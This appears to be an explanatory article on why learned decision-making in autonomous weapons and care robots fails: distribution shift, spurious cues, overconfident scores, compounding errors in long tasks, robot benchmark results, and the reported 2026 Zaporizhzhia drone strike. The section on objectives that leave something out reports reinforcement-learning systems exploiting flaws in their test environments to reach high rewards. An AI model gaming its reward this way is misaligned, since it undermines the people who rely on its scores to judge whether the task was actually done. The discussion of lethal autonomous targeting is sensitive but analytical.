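# How learned decision-making fails in autonomous weapons and care robots, and whether it does more harm than good

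## What do armed drones and care robots decide for themselves?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A care robot helps older or disabled people, or their carers, with physical tasks, monitoring, reminders or company. In both, engineers increasingly leave some decisions to a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that they derive from training examples instead of writing by hand. These policies operate among people, in conditions their designers only partly foresaw.

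How these machines fail depends on which choices they make, and many make few. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle describe drones as remote-controlled robots that can perform particular subtasks, such as surveillance, on their own. They also observe that people use "autonomous weapon" for so many technologies that it is often unclear which one they mean. The term "care robot" is also broad, covering both a furry toy seal and a machine that lifts patients out of bed.

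### The steps of a drone attack

Military analysts treat an attack as a chain of tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, that ends with a strike on the intended target. Any step can be automated. A drone's attack can be described in four steps: it navigates to the area, detects objects that might be targets, selects one, and attacks it. The table shows how operator and drone usually divide these steps at three degrees of autonomy, though real systems vary.

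| Step | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A pilot steers by video link; fixed code keeps the aircraft steady | A pilot steers until the last part of the flight | Software follows a route that operators loaded before launch |
| Detect | The pilot watches the video | The pilot, sometimes with a learned model marking candidates | A learned vision model |
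| Select | The pilot | The pilot, who designates one target | A learned model scores objects; fixed code applies the cut-off |
| Attack | The pilot steers to impact | Tracking software, often learned, holds the target and steers | Software steers to impact |

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of an attack on a target a person has chosen. Soldiers call it last-mile autonomy, and both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It is useful because radio jamming along the front is so heavy that many piloted drones lose their link before they arrive, and the software can keep tracking the target after the link drops. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres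 away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that a human decides whether to use the technology, though both claims rest on its word.

The software in such a test performs a difficult perceptual task, but it does not choose the vehicle. The weapon can still hit the wrong object, because the software's lock can slip from one object to another beside it.

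Operators send a fully autonomous drone to an area without designating a target, and its software looks for something that matches a category from its training. Ukrainian investigators say a Russian drone did this at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A fully autonomous drone and one with terminal guidance can have the same airframe, camera and computer. The Hindustan Times points out that they differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. An outside observer therefore cannot tell them apart in flight, and a software update can turn one into the other.

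### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the strike by matching a generalised target profile (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). A target profile is the set of sensed features that a weapon treats as marking something to attack. For a type of military vehicle, these might be its shape, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The British campaign group Article 36 points out in *Target profiles* (2020) that every system that finds and strikes targets independently must have one, whether or not anyone calls it that.

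Under this definition, as the ICRC itself notes, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, with weight as its target profile, and so do some of the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Navigating by itself does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense, nor does locking on to a target that somebody defined beforehand, so terminal guidance does not qualify.

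The United States draws nearly the same line for its own forces. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A "semi-autonomous" weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive explicitly includes terminal guidance in this category. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

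The two definitions mostly agree on drones but differ on mines, which the ICRC includes and the Department of Defense leaves out of its directive. The directive also considers intended use, not only capability. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no special senior review if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines one borderline case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones might then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether a person has still selected the targets if they do. He also finds no agreed meaning for the directive's central requirement,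 that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The policy's wording may change. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced an order for an updated directive. The Hindustan Times reports that the order was dated June 5 and set a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. In October, the newspaper still described the policy in the existing terms.

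Who selects the target is a firmer test of what a weapon decides for itself than the "loop" many writers use to sort weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) distinguishes weapons that need a person to complete each action (in the loop), weapons that act while a person can step in (on the loop) and weapons that select and engage targets by themselves (out of the loop). It illustrates the problem with this scheme using a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a zone. A commander can switch the gun off, which sounds like supervision, but the gun picks its own targets and may fire faster than anyone can react.

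The machine is still not a decision-maker in the full sense. In the 2025 edition of the same paper, the ICRC objects to saying that weapons make a "decision", because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. "Select" here means only that software, not a person, determined which object the weapon hit.

Autonomous weapons in this broad sense are decades old, and according to the ICRC, militaries have tended to use them cautiously. They typically target missiles, radars and warships. Civilians are usually absent or kept out, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and in almost all cases an operator supervises in real time. Mines are the exception to this caution. Using a cheap drone to look for a category of object over an inhabited town departs from nearly all of these practices.

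### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions for a person to approve. The ICRC excludes them from its definition of autonomous weapons because they don't apply force. The best-known reported examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that both generate and rank targets for human approval. According to the Hindustan Times, the Israeli military denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources.

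The boundary between human and machine decisions depends on what the human's approval involves, and US doctrine on this is changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes systems in which a human initiates each action as current practice, and systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors as a future development. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is compatible with the revision, since the official was describing present systems.

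### How a model learns, scores and acts

A vision model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it thousands of pictures that people have labelled, for example as "truck" or "no truck". For each picture, the model produces a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label and shifts the numbers slightly, so that the same picture would score closer to the right answer next time. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the numbers and load the model onto the drone or robot.

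The model learns to recognize trucks from labeled pictures, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. It picks up whatever tended to appear with the label, which may include the kind of road the trucks were usually on.

The model turns each camera image into scores, and ordinary code compares them with a threshold that a person chose. If the threshold for a truck is 0.8, an object that scores 0.83 triggers the action and one that scores 0.79 does not, though the difference may be due to a shadow. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would produce fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it to 0.6 would do the reverse. Unless the model separates trucks perfectly from everything else, no threshold eliminates both errors. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability only if someone has checked that nine in ten objects with that score are trucks, using images like those the machine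 will process. A model with only two labels will also score a tractor or a tent on the same scale.

*Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) describes a military version of this chain in which sensors collect data, algorithms classify it against target profiles that people encoded earlier, and actuators apply force, with no human evaluating the data in between. A fall alarm in a care home can work the same way up to the last step. Its model scores the signal from a camera or wristband, and the alarm calls a carer if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold makes sense because a false alarm only sends the carer down the corridor unnecessarily, while a missed fall can leave someone on the floor for hours. With a weapon near civilians, a false alarm may kill someone. In both cases, people weigh the consequences of each error when they set the threshold, well before the event.

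A learned policy that moves a robot's arm takes in camera images and joint positions many times a second and returns the next small movement each time. There may therefore be no single moment when a score crosses a threshold.

The models aboard small drones are modest. The Hindustan Times explains that a narrow classifier, which recognises a single class of object, can run on a consumer computer board and still determine what the drone attacks. The largest language models run in data centres and learn in large part from text. Their results in mathematics or programming are little guide to whether a small classifier will mistake a water tank for a fuel tank in fog, and their typical faults, such as inventing facts, do not carry over directly either. These results and faults are more relevant to decision-support systems, which can run on large computers far from the front, and to talking companions,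 which may use a language model for conversation.

### What care robots do by themselves

The overview *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) divides assistive robots into service robots, which do practical jobs, and social robots, which offer conversation and company. Masala and Giorgi are computer scientists who are hopeful about the technology, so their statements about what does not yet work carry some weight.

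Robot pets are the simplest companions. Care homes use affordable robot cats and dogs, as well as a robot seal called Paro, often with people who have dementia. Makers script most of what these pets do so that they behave predictably, which can reassure someone with a cognitive impairment. Talking companions such as ElliQ and Pepper depend much more on learned models. These models turn speech into text and may estimate the user's mood from voice or face. The reply can come from a script or a language model.

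Monitors watch for problems and alert a person. Masala and Giorgi report growing research on fall prevention and detection, commonly using deep learning (training of many-layered models) on data from networked sensors. The learned part interprets the signal, fixed code sends the alert, and a carer decides what to do, so a fall monitor works much like decision support. Automatic medicine dispensers are similar, though they need no learning to follow a dose schedule. One commercial dispenser, the Pria, adds facial recognition, voice assistance and a remote link to carers.

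Robots that lift, dress or bathe people are much further from ordinary use. Masala and Giorgi describe two nursing robots, Robear and HUG, as prototypes that are not yet in normal use, and the research on dressing and bathing as initial studies. They attribute the difficulty to the limits on contact between robot and person and to each patient's physical condition, especially when the patient is frail. Fetching is easier because the robot can keep its distance. Fetching robots typically combine learned recognition of objects and people with hand-written route-planning code.

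General-purpose humanoids, with arms and hands meant for many household jobs, are the newest type and the hardest to assess from outside. Developers commonly train the robots' learned policies on recordings of people doing the task, many of them made through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The same link lets a remote worker take over in a home when the policy gets stuck. A film of a humanoid folding laundry is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless the maker states whether a person or the policy was controlling the robot.

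### Why study the two together

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey discussed care robots and military robots together in a short 2008 article in *Science*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has also written about both, asking who could be held responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon and how robots would affect the care of older people.

There are two reasons to compare armed drones with care robots. First, civilian products and weapons use very similar computer vision, although the training data may differ, as the entry *Warfare* notes of self-driving cars. Second, an error in either system can injure someone who neither chose it nor controls it. Someone sheltering beside a building did not agree to the drone overhead and cannot correct it. A care-home resident with dementia may never have agreed to the robot that the management bought, and may be unable to stop it or report that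 it went wrong.

Armed drones and care robots differ mainly in purpose, because people build weapons to harm and care robots to help. A weapon that works perfectly still kills, so it fails when it hits the wrong person or object, whereas any injury a care robot causes is a failure. Weapons also face opponents who try to fool them. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and deliberate deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Few people in a care home have a motive to deceive a robot. When the right action is unclear, a weapon can usually hold fire, though this may endanger the soldiers who rely on it, but a robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed cannot safely stop.

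## Why do learned systems fail in conditions nobody planned for?

A weapon can hold fire when the right action is unclear, but only if its system detects the uncertainty. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it only fits the model's outputs to the training examples. The model's responses to other inputs are an unspecified by-product of that fitting.

Drones and care robots share the resulting failure modes (distinct ways of going wrong, each with its own cause and consequence). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons make accidents more dangerous because each one can do far more harm, not because the weapons fail in new ways.

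### Conditions that differ from the training examples

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose engineers train a drone's vision model on pictures of trucks from a single summer. In winter, snow covers the bonnets and the low sun throws long shadows, so the patterns the model computes from a truck no longer resemble those it computed in training, but it still returns a score. A robot that fetches objects has the same problem if its training demonstrations come from a bright show flat and it then works in a bedroom with a patterned carpet, a walking frame and one dim lamp.

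Some shift is unavoidable, so the practical issue is how fast performance falls. Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance after a small change in conditions. Designers easily underestimate brittleness because a person who can recognise a truck in July can also recognise one in January.

A long record without trouble can also be misleading. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an old example from adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings based on the signals they receive. Some would run a plant steadily for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, then settle down again. The steady plant's signals carried too little information to determine the right settings, so the settings drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller recovered. Designers could not predict the problem because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant. A vision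 model whose settings are fixed after training does not drift like this, but months of trouble-free service in one care home still provide little information about situations that never came up there.

Engineers often add random noise during training to make a policy more robust. This helps the policy handle noise, but can leave rare and severe failures in place. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose disturbances to make a learned agent fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. In a war, the enemy has every reason to look for failures in the same way.

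### Cues that merely accompanied the right answer

A model can score well in training by relying on something that has little to do with the task. If the trucks in a drone's training images were nearly always on dirt roads, the drone may give a tractor on a farm track a high score for being a truck and give a truck in a car park a low one. A care robot that always found the water glass to the right of the lamp in training may have learned the location instead of the glass, in which case it will pick up a denture pot left there.

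A neural network can learn to rely on an incidental feature of its training data instead of the thing it was meant to recognize. The usual illustration is a story in which the US military trained a network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. In the common version, it worked perfectly until someone noticed that the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The story has no confirmed source, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who traced published versions back over decades, concluded that it probably never happened.

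Research on image classifiers provides better evidence. According to Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, these models rely partly on patterns too faint for people to notice. The patterns predict the right label, even in pictures from other collections, and models trained not to use them are less accurate. Developers who select models by accuracy therefore tend to choose ones that use them. But the patterns can change while the picture looks the same to a person.

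### High scores for unfamiliar things

A model that sorts images into "truck" and "no truck" typically adds up the evidence it finds into one number, z, and converts z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The score is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 2, and 0.98 when z is 4. The formula doesn't measure whether the training images contained anything similar to the new image. If boxy edges and engine heat count as evidence for a truck, a combine harvester that is bigger and hotter than any truck can score higher than real trucks.

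Models with more labels have a related weakness. A medicine dispenser might use a camera and a model that distinguishes five kinds of pill. The five scores must add up to 1, so when the pharmacy switches to a new generic, the model still divides the total among the five old pills. If the new pill looks somewhat more like one of them than the others, most of the total can go to that one.

Raising the threshold removes many ordinary false alarms, though the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare real targets are. It does little about an unfamiliar object that scores 0.98. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to tune and test it on examples they thought of, so it is least reliable on inputs they didn't anticipate. High scores can also be unstable. Williams and Yampolskiy note that researchers have made classifiers fail by changing a single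 pixel.

### Objectives that leave something out

An unmodelled variable is something that affects whether an action is right or safe but is absent from the system's inputs, training or objective. For example, a drone's steering policy might be rewarded in training only for closing the distance to a chosen vehicle. That reward is the same whether or not an ambulance has pulled up beside the vehicle. Similarly, if a feeding robot's objective depends only on whether the cup reached the resident's lips, the robot gets the highest score even when the tea is scalding or she has turned her head away.

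This failure differs from those above because the system is working as specified, so extra training makes it better at the wrong thing. Williams and Yampolskiy describe it in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A system that reaches an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its test environment is, in their words, "simply doing what was specified". They add that closing off such shortcuts always lowers the reward. A team that judges its progress by the reward therefore has a reason to leave the shortcuts open.

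### Small errors over a long task

Drones and robots act in sequences, and each action changes what the camera sees next. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If any error ends the task, a policy that gets 99% of its steps right fails nearly two 100-step tasks in three. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance of success to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Reaching 99% requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But at a 0.1% error rate, a 1,000-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time, and a policy that issues ten commands a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

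This calculation overestimates the risk of failure in tasks where a robot can recover from many of its errors, for example by reaching again for a door handle it missed. It underestimates the risk when one error makes the next more likely, and policies copied from human demonstrations are especially prone to this.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed how much worse a model can perform than the expert it learns to copy. The expert demonstrates a task of T steps, and in the situations the expert visited, the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. A mistake can take the model somewhere the expert never went, where the training data offer no guidance, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the model's total penalty can exceed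 the expert's by as much as T²ε, so the potential loss grows with the square of the task's length.

A policy with an error rate of 0.1% per step would make an average of 0.1 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task if it always got back on course at once. If it never got back on course after its first error, the averages would be about 5 and about 19, so doubling the task's length would nearly quadruple the number of wrong steps. This is a worst case, and many tasks can still succeed despite small deviations.

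Failure in a drone can start with tracking software that updates its stored image of the target from each new frame. If the image includes a strip of the wall behind the vehicle, the next match is slightly more likely to include wall, and after a few seconds the tracker can be locked onto the wall. A care robot helping someone dress may grip a sleeve two centimetres too low, so the fabric catches on the elbow. If none of its training demonstrations included a snagged sleeve, the robot may just keep pulling.

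Training on corrections reduces this problem. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learned policy runs the task, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add these labels to the training data and train it again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If an expert could recover from a mistake with limited further error, the policy's extra error then grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². In a kart-racing video game, a policy trained this way stopped falling off the track, while one trained only on the original demonstrations kept falling off.

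The method requires letting robots make real mistakes. Remote workers who take over from a stuck household robot produce useful corrections as part of their job. But developers can't let a lifting robot drop residents to see how it behaves afterwards, so for dangerous tasks they depend on dummies and simulation.

### Tests that change the scene

Researchers have measured brittleness closely in vision-language-action models, learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements of a robot arm. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated chores such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Leading models complete more than 95% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects' starting positions changed too slightly for the eye to detect.

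Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Three models that had scored above 90% did far worse when objects moved or tasks changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was meant to pick up, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

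Zhou and colleagues call this rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports the same behaviour but notes that the behaviour alone does not establish memorisation as the cause. Reliance on an accompanying cue, in this case the usual position, fits the evidence well. The experiments did not measure confidence, so they do not show whether the models were also overconfident.

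*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how seven kinds of change affected ten models. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks and 92.4% with a new background, but only 59.7% when the main camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. For π0, a different starting pose cut success from 94.2% to 6.6%. A carer could cause roughly this kind of change by nudging a robot's arm before switching it on.

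Rewording the instruction hurt performance comparatively little, so Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT was using the instruction. When they gave it no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both on the table, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task. A model can thus look robust to rewording because the words have little influence on what it does.

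Real rooms also routinely differ from training scenes in several ways at once, and together these changes can reduce success more than their separate effects would predict. If one change cuts a model's success rate to 60% of normal and another cuts it to 80%, both together would cut it to 48% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and found lower success rates than this calculation predicts.

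Three tests from 2026 added changes that resemble faults in working machines. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covered parts of the camera image, delayed it, or made the images from two cameras conflict. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared changes made before a task with changes made during it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also disturbed the arm's readings of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. The table gives each model's average success rate with and without the changes, and includes π0.5 for every test. The π0.5 figure for the oldest test comes from later work because Fei and colleagues did not include that model.

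| Test | Models | All models, unchanged (%) | All models, changed (%) | π0.5, unchanged → changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 10 | 76.5–97.6 | 15.6–69.6 | 96.9 → 85.7 |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | 6 | 92.5–98.8 | 56.4–67.3 | 97.2 → 64.5 |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes before the task | 17 | 63.8–98.5 | 33.9–71.2 | 93.3 → 66.7 |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes during the task | 17 | 63.8–98.5 | 35.3–81.8 | 93.3 → 73.8 |
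| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 79.0–97.0 | 39.7–62.7 | 97.0 → 62.7 |

These averages depend on which changes the researchers chose and how severe they made them, so they can't be compared across rows or used to estimate how often a robot would fail in a real home. The *LIBERO-VPro* average even includes conditions in which success is doubtful evidence of skill, such as picking up an object the cameras can't see. But within each row, the models faced the same changes, and all of them performed much worse.

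In *LIBERO-VPro*, models succeeded 81% to 93% of the time when the target object was hidden, probably because it was in its usual place. Success fell to between 17% and 35% when one camera's images were out of date, and to below 46% when the task required an extra or altered action, such as opening a closed container before putting something in it.

Delay also reduced success in the tests by Chen and colleagues. With a five-step delay between command and movement, the longest tested, the seven models kept between 16% and 45% of their normal success rates. Randomly dropping some commands did less harm, possibly because the next image shows the missed movement and the policy can correct for it, whereas under a constant delay the arm has already moved by the time each correction takes effect.

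A good average score can also hide near-total failure in one condition. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, although it had the best overall score in that test. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68%. In the instruction tests, adding one irrelevant clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero, while five of the other models kept 60% or more. So the text can influence OpenVLA-OFT's movements after all, even when it is irrelevant to the task.

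The LIBERO tests record only whether the arm completed the task, so an arm that swung through the space where a person's face would be could still count as successful. Chen and colleagues list recovery time and movement quality as things still to measure.

### Will more data and larger models remove the problem?

An optimist can point out that the worst of these scores come from older models and narrow training sets. Developers now train on more varied recordings, generate further variations in simulation, and build on large models that can already recognise a soup tin from many angles. *OpenWAM* (2026), which compares two families of robot policy, concludes that pretraining data that is large and diverse enough can make up for the weaknesses of either.

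This has clearly helped. The best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues first tested succeeded in 69.6% of the altered tasks. A newer model in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 80.0% of the same 10,030 altered tasks without extra training on them, compared with 96.8% of the originals. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5%, also without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Faster-WAM* (2026) both list 85.7% for π0.5, but they took the figure from earlier work, so they are not independent confirmations. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its good results on the same test to a strong underlying vision-language model, which supports the optimist's point about scale.

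Extra training on varied scenes teaches a model to handle the variations in its training set, but apparently little beyond them. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra successful runs in varied scenes, and its overall score on their test rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* later reported results for a version trained on the same kind of data. It scored 59.2% on changes made before the task, against 59.3% for the comparable version without the extra data, and half a percentage point lower than that version on changes made during the task.

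π0.5 is a similar case. *ΔWAM* gives its results on an altered version of RoboTwin, a simulation with two robot arms. Its success rate there fell from 78.4% to 58.6% on average. With changed lighting it succeeded in 49.6% of the two-armed tasks, compared with 96.9% in Fei and colleagues' test. Resistance to bad lighting in one simulator is evidently not a general property that the model carries from job to job.

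Some newer models hold up better. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate when the change came before the task (71.2%), and LingBot-VA had the highest when it came during the task (81.8%). LingBot-VA is a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will look next as well as how to move. But *Faster-WAM* lists it at 69.5% on the test by Fei and colleagues, well behind π0.5, so the ranking depends on which changes the testers choose. One change to how the arm carried out its commands left 15 of the 17 policies with success rates of 5% or less, including MolmoAct2 at 0%.

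Almost all of these figures come from simulation, which contains only the variations that somebody programmed. The tests on physical robots are small but show similar failures. *LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 runs with a real arm, covering two models and two tasks, in which missing camera views and unfamiliar layouts again caused large drops in performance. The effect of out-of-date images varied by task and model. In *ΔWAM*, π0.5 scored 0.73 out of 1 for progress on moving ingredients under normal conditions, but 0.10 with a new background. The paper's own model scored 0.63 and 0.60 in the same two conditions. Three trials per condition can reveal a large drop, but are far too few to show that a robot is safe.

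The case for scale is strongest for distribution shift, because broader training data cover more of the situations a system might meet. Scale should also reduce reliance on false cues, provided that the extra data include cases where those cues are misleading. More pictures of trucks won't help if they all come from dirt roads too. Scale helps least when the objective leaves something out. A larger model trained to get the cup to the resident's lips will do so more reliably, but its objective still won't cover the temperature of the tea unless the training or the instructions include it.

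None of this gives a failure rate for armed drones, whose vision models do a different job from those that guide a robot arm over a table. If anything, the remedy is harder to apply to drones. Their cheap computer boards limit the size of the model, and the people it is meant to detect change their behaviour and equipment once they learn what it detects. Data for correcting mistakes are also scarce, because a drone that explodes on impact destroys its camera, and jamming may already have cut the video link needed to record the mistake.

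## What has gone wrong with drones that choose their own targets?

Evidence about armed drones has to come from wars and military trials, where outsiders can rarely check what the software did. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Operators sent a drone towards a petrol station, but it hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

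### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing aircraft. In August, the New York Times published an investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, explains how these sources think the drone worked. An operator programs a route to a place such as a petrol station. On the final approach, the software looks for a type of object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and targets it.

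Nobody saw the software make this choice. The investigators inferred it from the wreckage and from how the drones behaved in the air.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator | No pilot steered the last part of the flight | Ukrainian investigators |
| About six drones flew together, and none sent radio signals | No pilot was watching through the cameras | Ukrainian air defence officials |
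| The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars | They could run a vision model on board | Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could stay on course by matching the ground to pictures | Ukrainian experts |
| The computer held code that named kinds of object | The software picked the final target | Ukrainian experts |

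Most of this evidence would also fit a drone that doesn't choose its own target. A drone that flies to stored coordinates and crashes there needs no antenna, sends no signals, and may well use a camera, a small computer and terrain images to navigate. Ukrainian investigators have linked the same Nvidia computer to four families of Russian weapon, including a cruise missile, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The claim that this drone chose its own target therefore depends mainly on its code, and the public has only Ukrainian experts' account of that code.

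The reporters could confirm less. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two similar drones, but the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the strike looks abroad. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, also told the newspaper that Ukraine was testing target-selecting software in occupied Crimea, which would be an odd disclosure if the aim were only to make Russia look bad. The drone probably did select its own target, but it is less certain that the target was a propane tank, because the drone never reached one.

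It is also unclear how much the drone selected for itself. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that operators had directed it towards a specific petrol station. If the station was the target and the software only chose which part to hit, this was close to terminal guidance. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it came across near the end of its route, the drone meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian experts' description of the code fits the second reading better, but they have not said how large an area the software was allowed to search.

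Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) broadened her claim to the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, but landmines also kill without one.

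### What caused the three deaths?

The deaths in the strike followed from a human decision, a software decision and a crash, so "AI error" describes only part of the cause. The three need different remedies.

People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, which endangered civilians no matter what guided the drone. A skilled pilot who hit the propane tanks could have killed more people than the crash did, and better recognition software would only have made such a hit more likely.

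The software's developers had apparently trained it to find propane tanks, and there were propane tanks at the station. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it mistook something else for a tank, as a truck detector might mistake a combine harvester for a truck. The system seems to have worked as specified, but as far as the accounts show, the specification covered what to attack and did not account for people nearby.

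Who died depended on where the drone crashed. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear the apartment building on its approach and detonated near people sheltering below. Nobody has published a cause. The stored images may not have recorded the building's height, or wind may have pushed the drone off its path. The software may also have steered the drone towards a tank on a path through the building, in which case its choice of target helped cause the crash. In the first two cases, a drone flying to fixed coordinates without target recognition could have hit the same building.

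A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall or the people and pulled away. But jamming cuts many of those links, and a pilot who had set out to hit a petrol station might not have cared. The strike is therefore weak evidence that machines choose targets worse than people do. It is better evidence that a drone nobody can steer or call off still has to get past everything between the launch site and the target.

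Russia and Ukraine are both still experimenting with these drones. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In Crimea, Ukraine has aimed its own system at fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those attacks. Zaporizhzhia's defenders evidently believe the investigators' theory. Besides hanging about 240 miles of netting, they have propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

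### The test near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays the claim, which Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy made to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters, set to "Terminator mode", to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed or destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

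On this account, people chose only the area and the time and left every other decision to the software. They delegated more than the operators in Zaporizhzhia, who at least named a building. This also differs from approving the output of a decision-support system.

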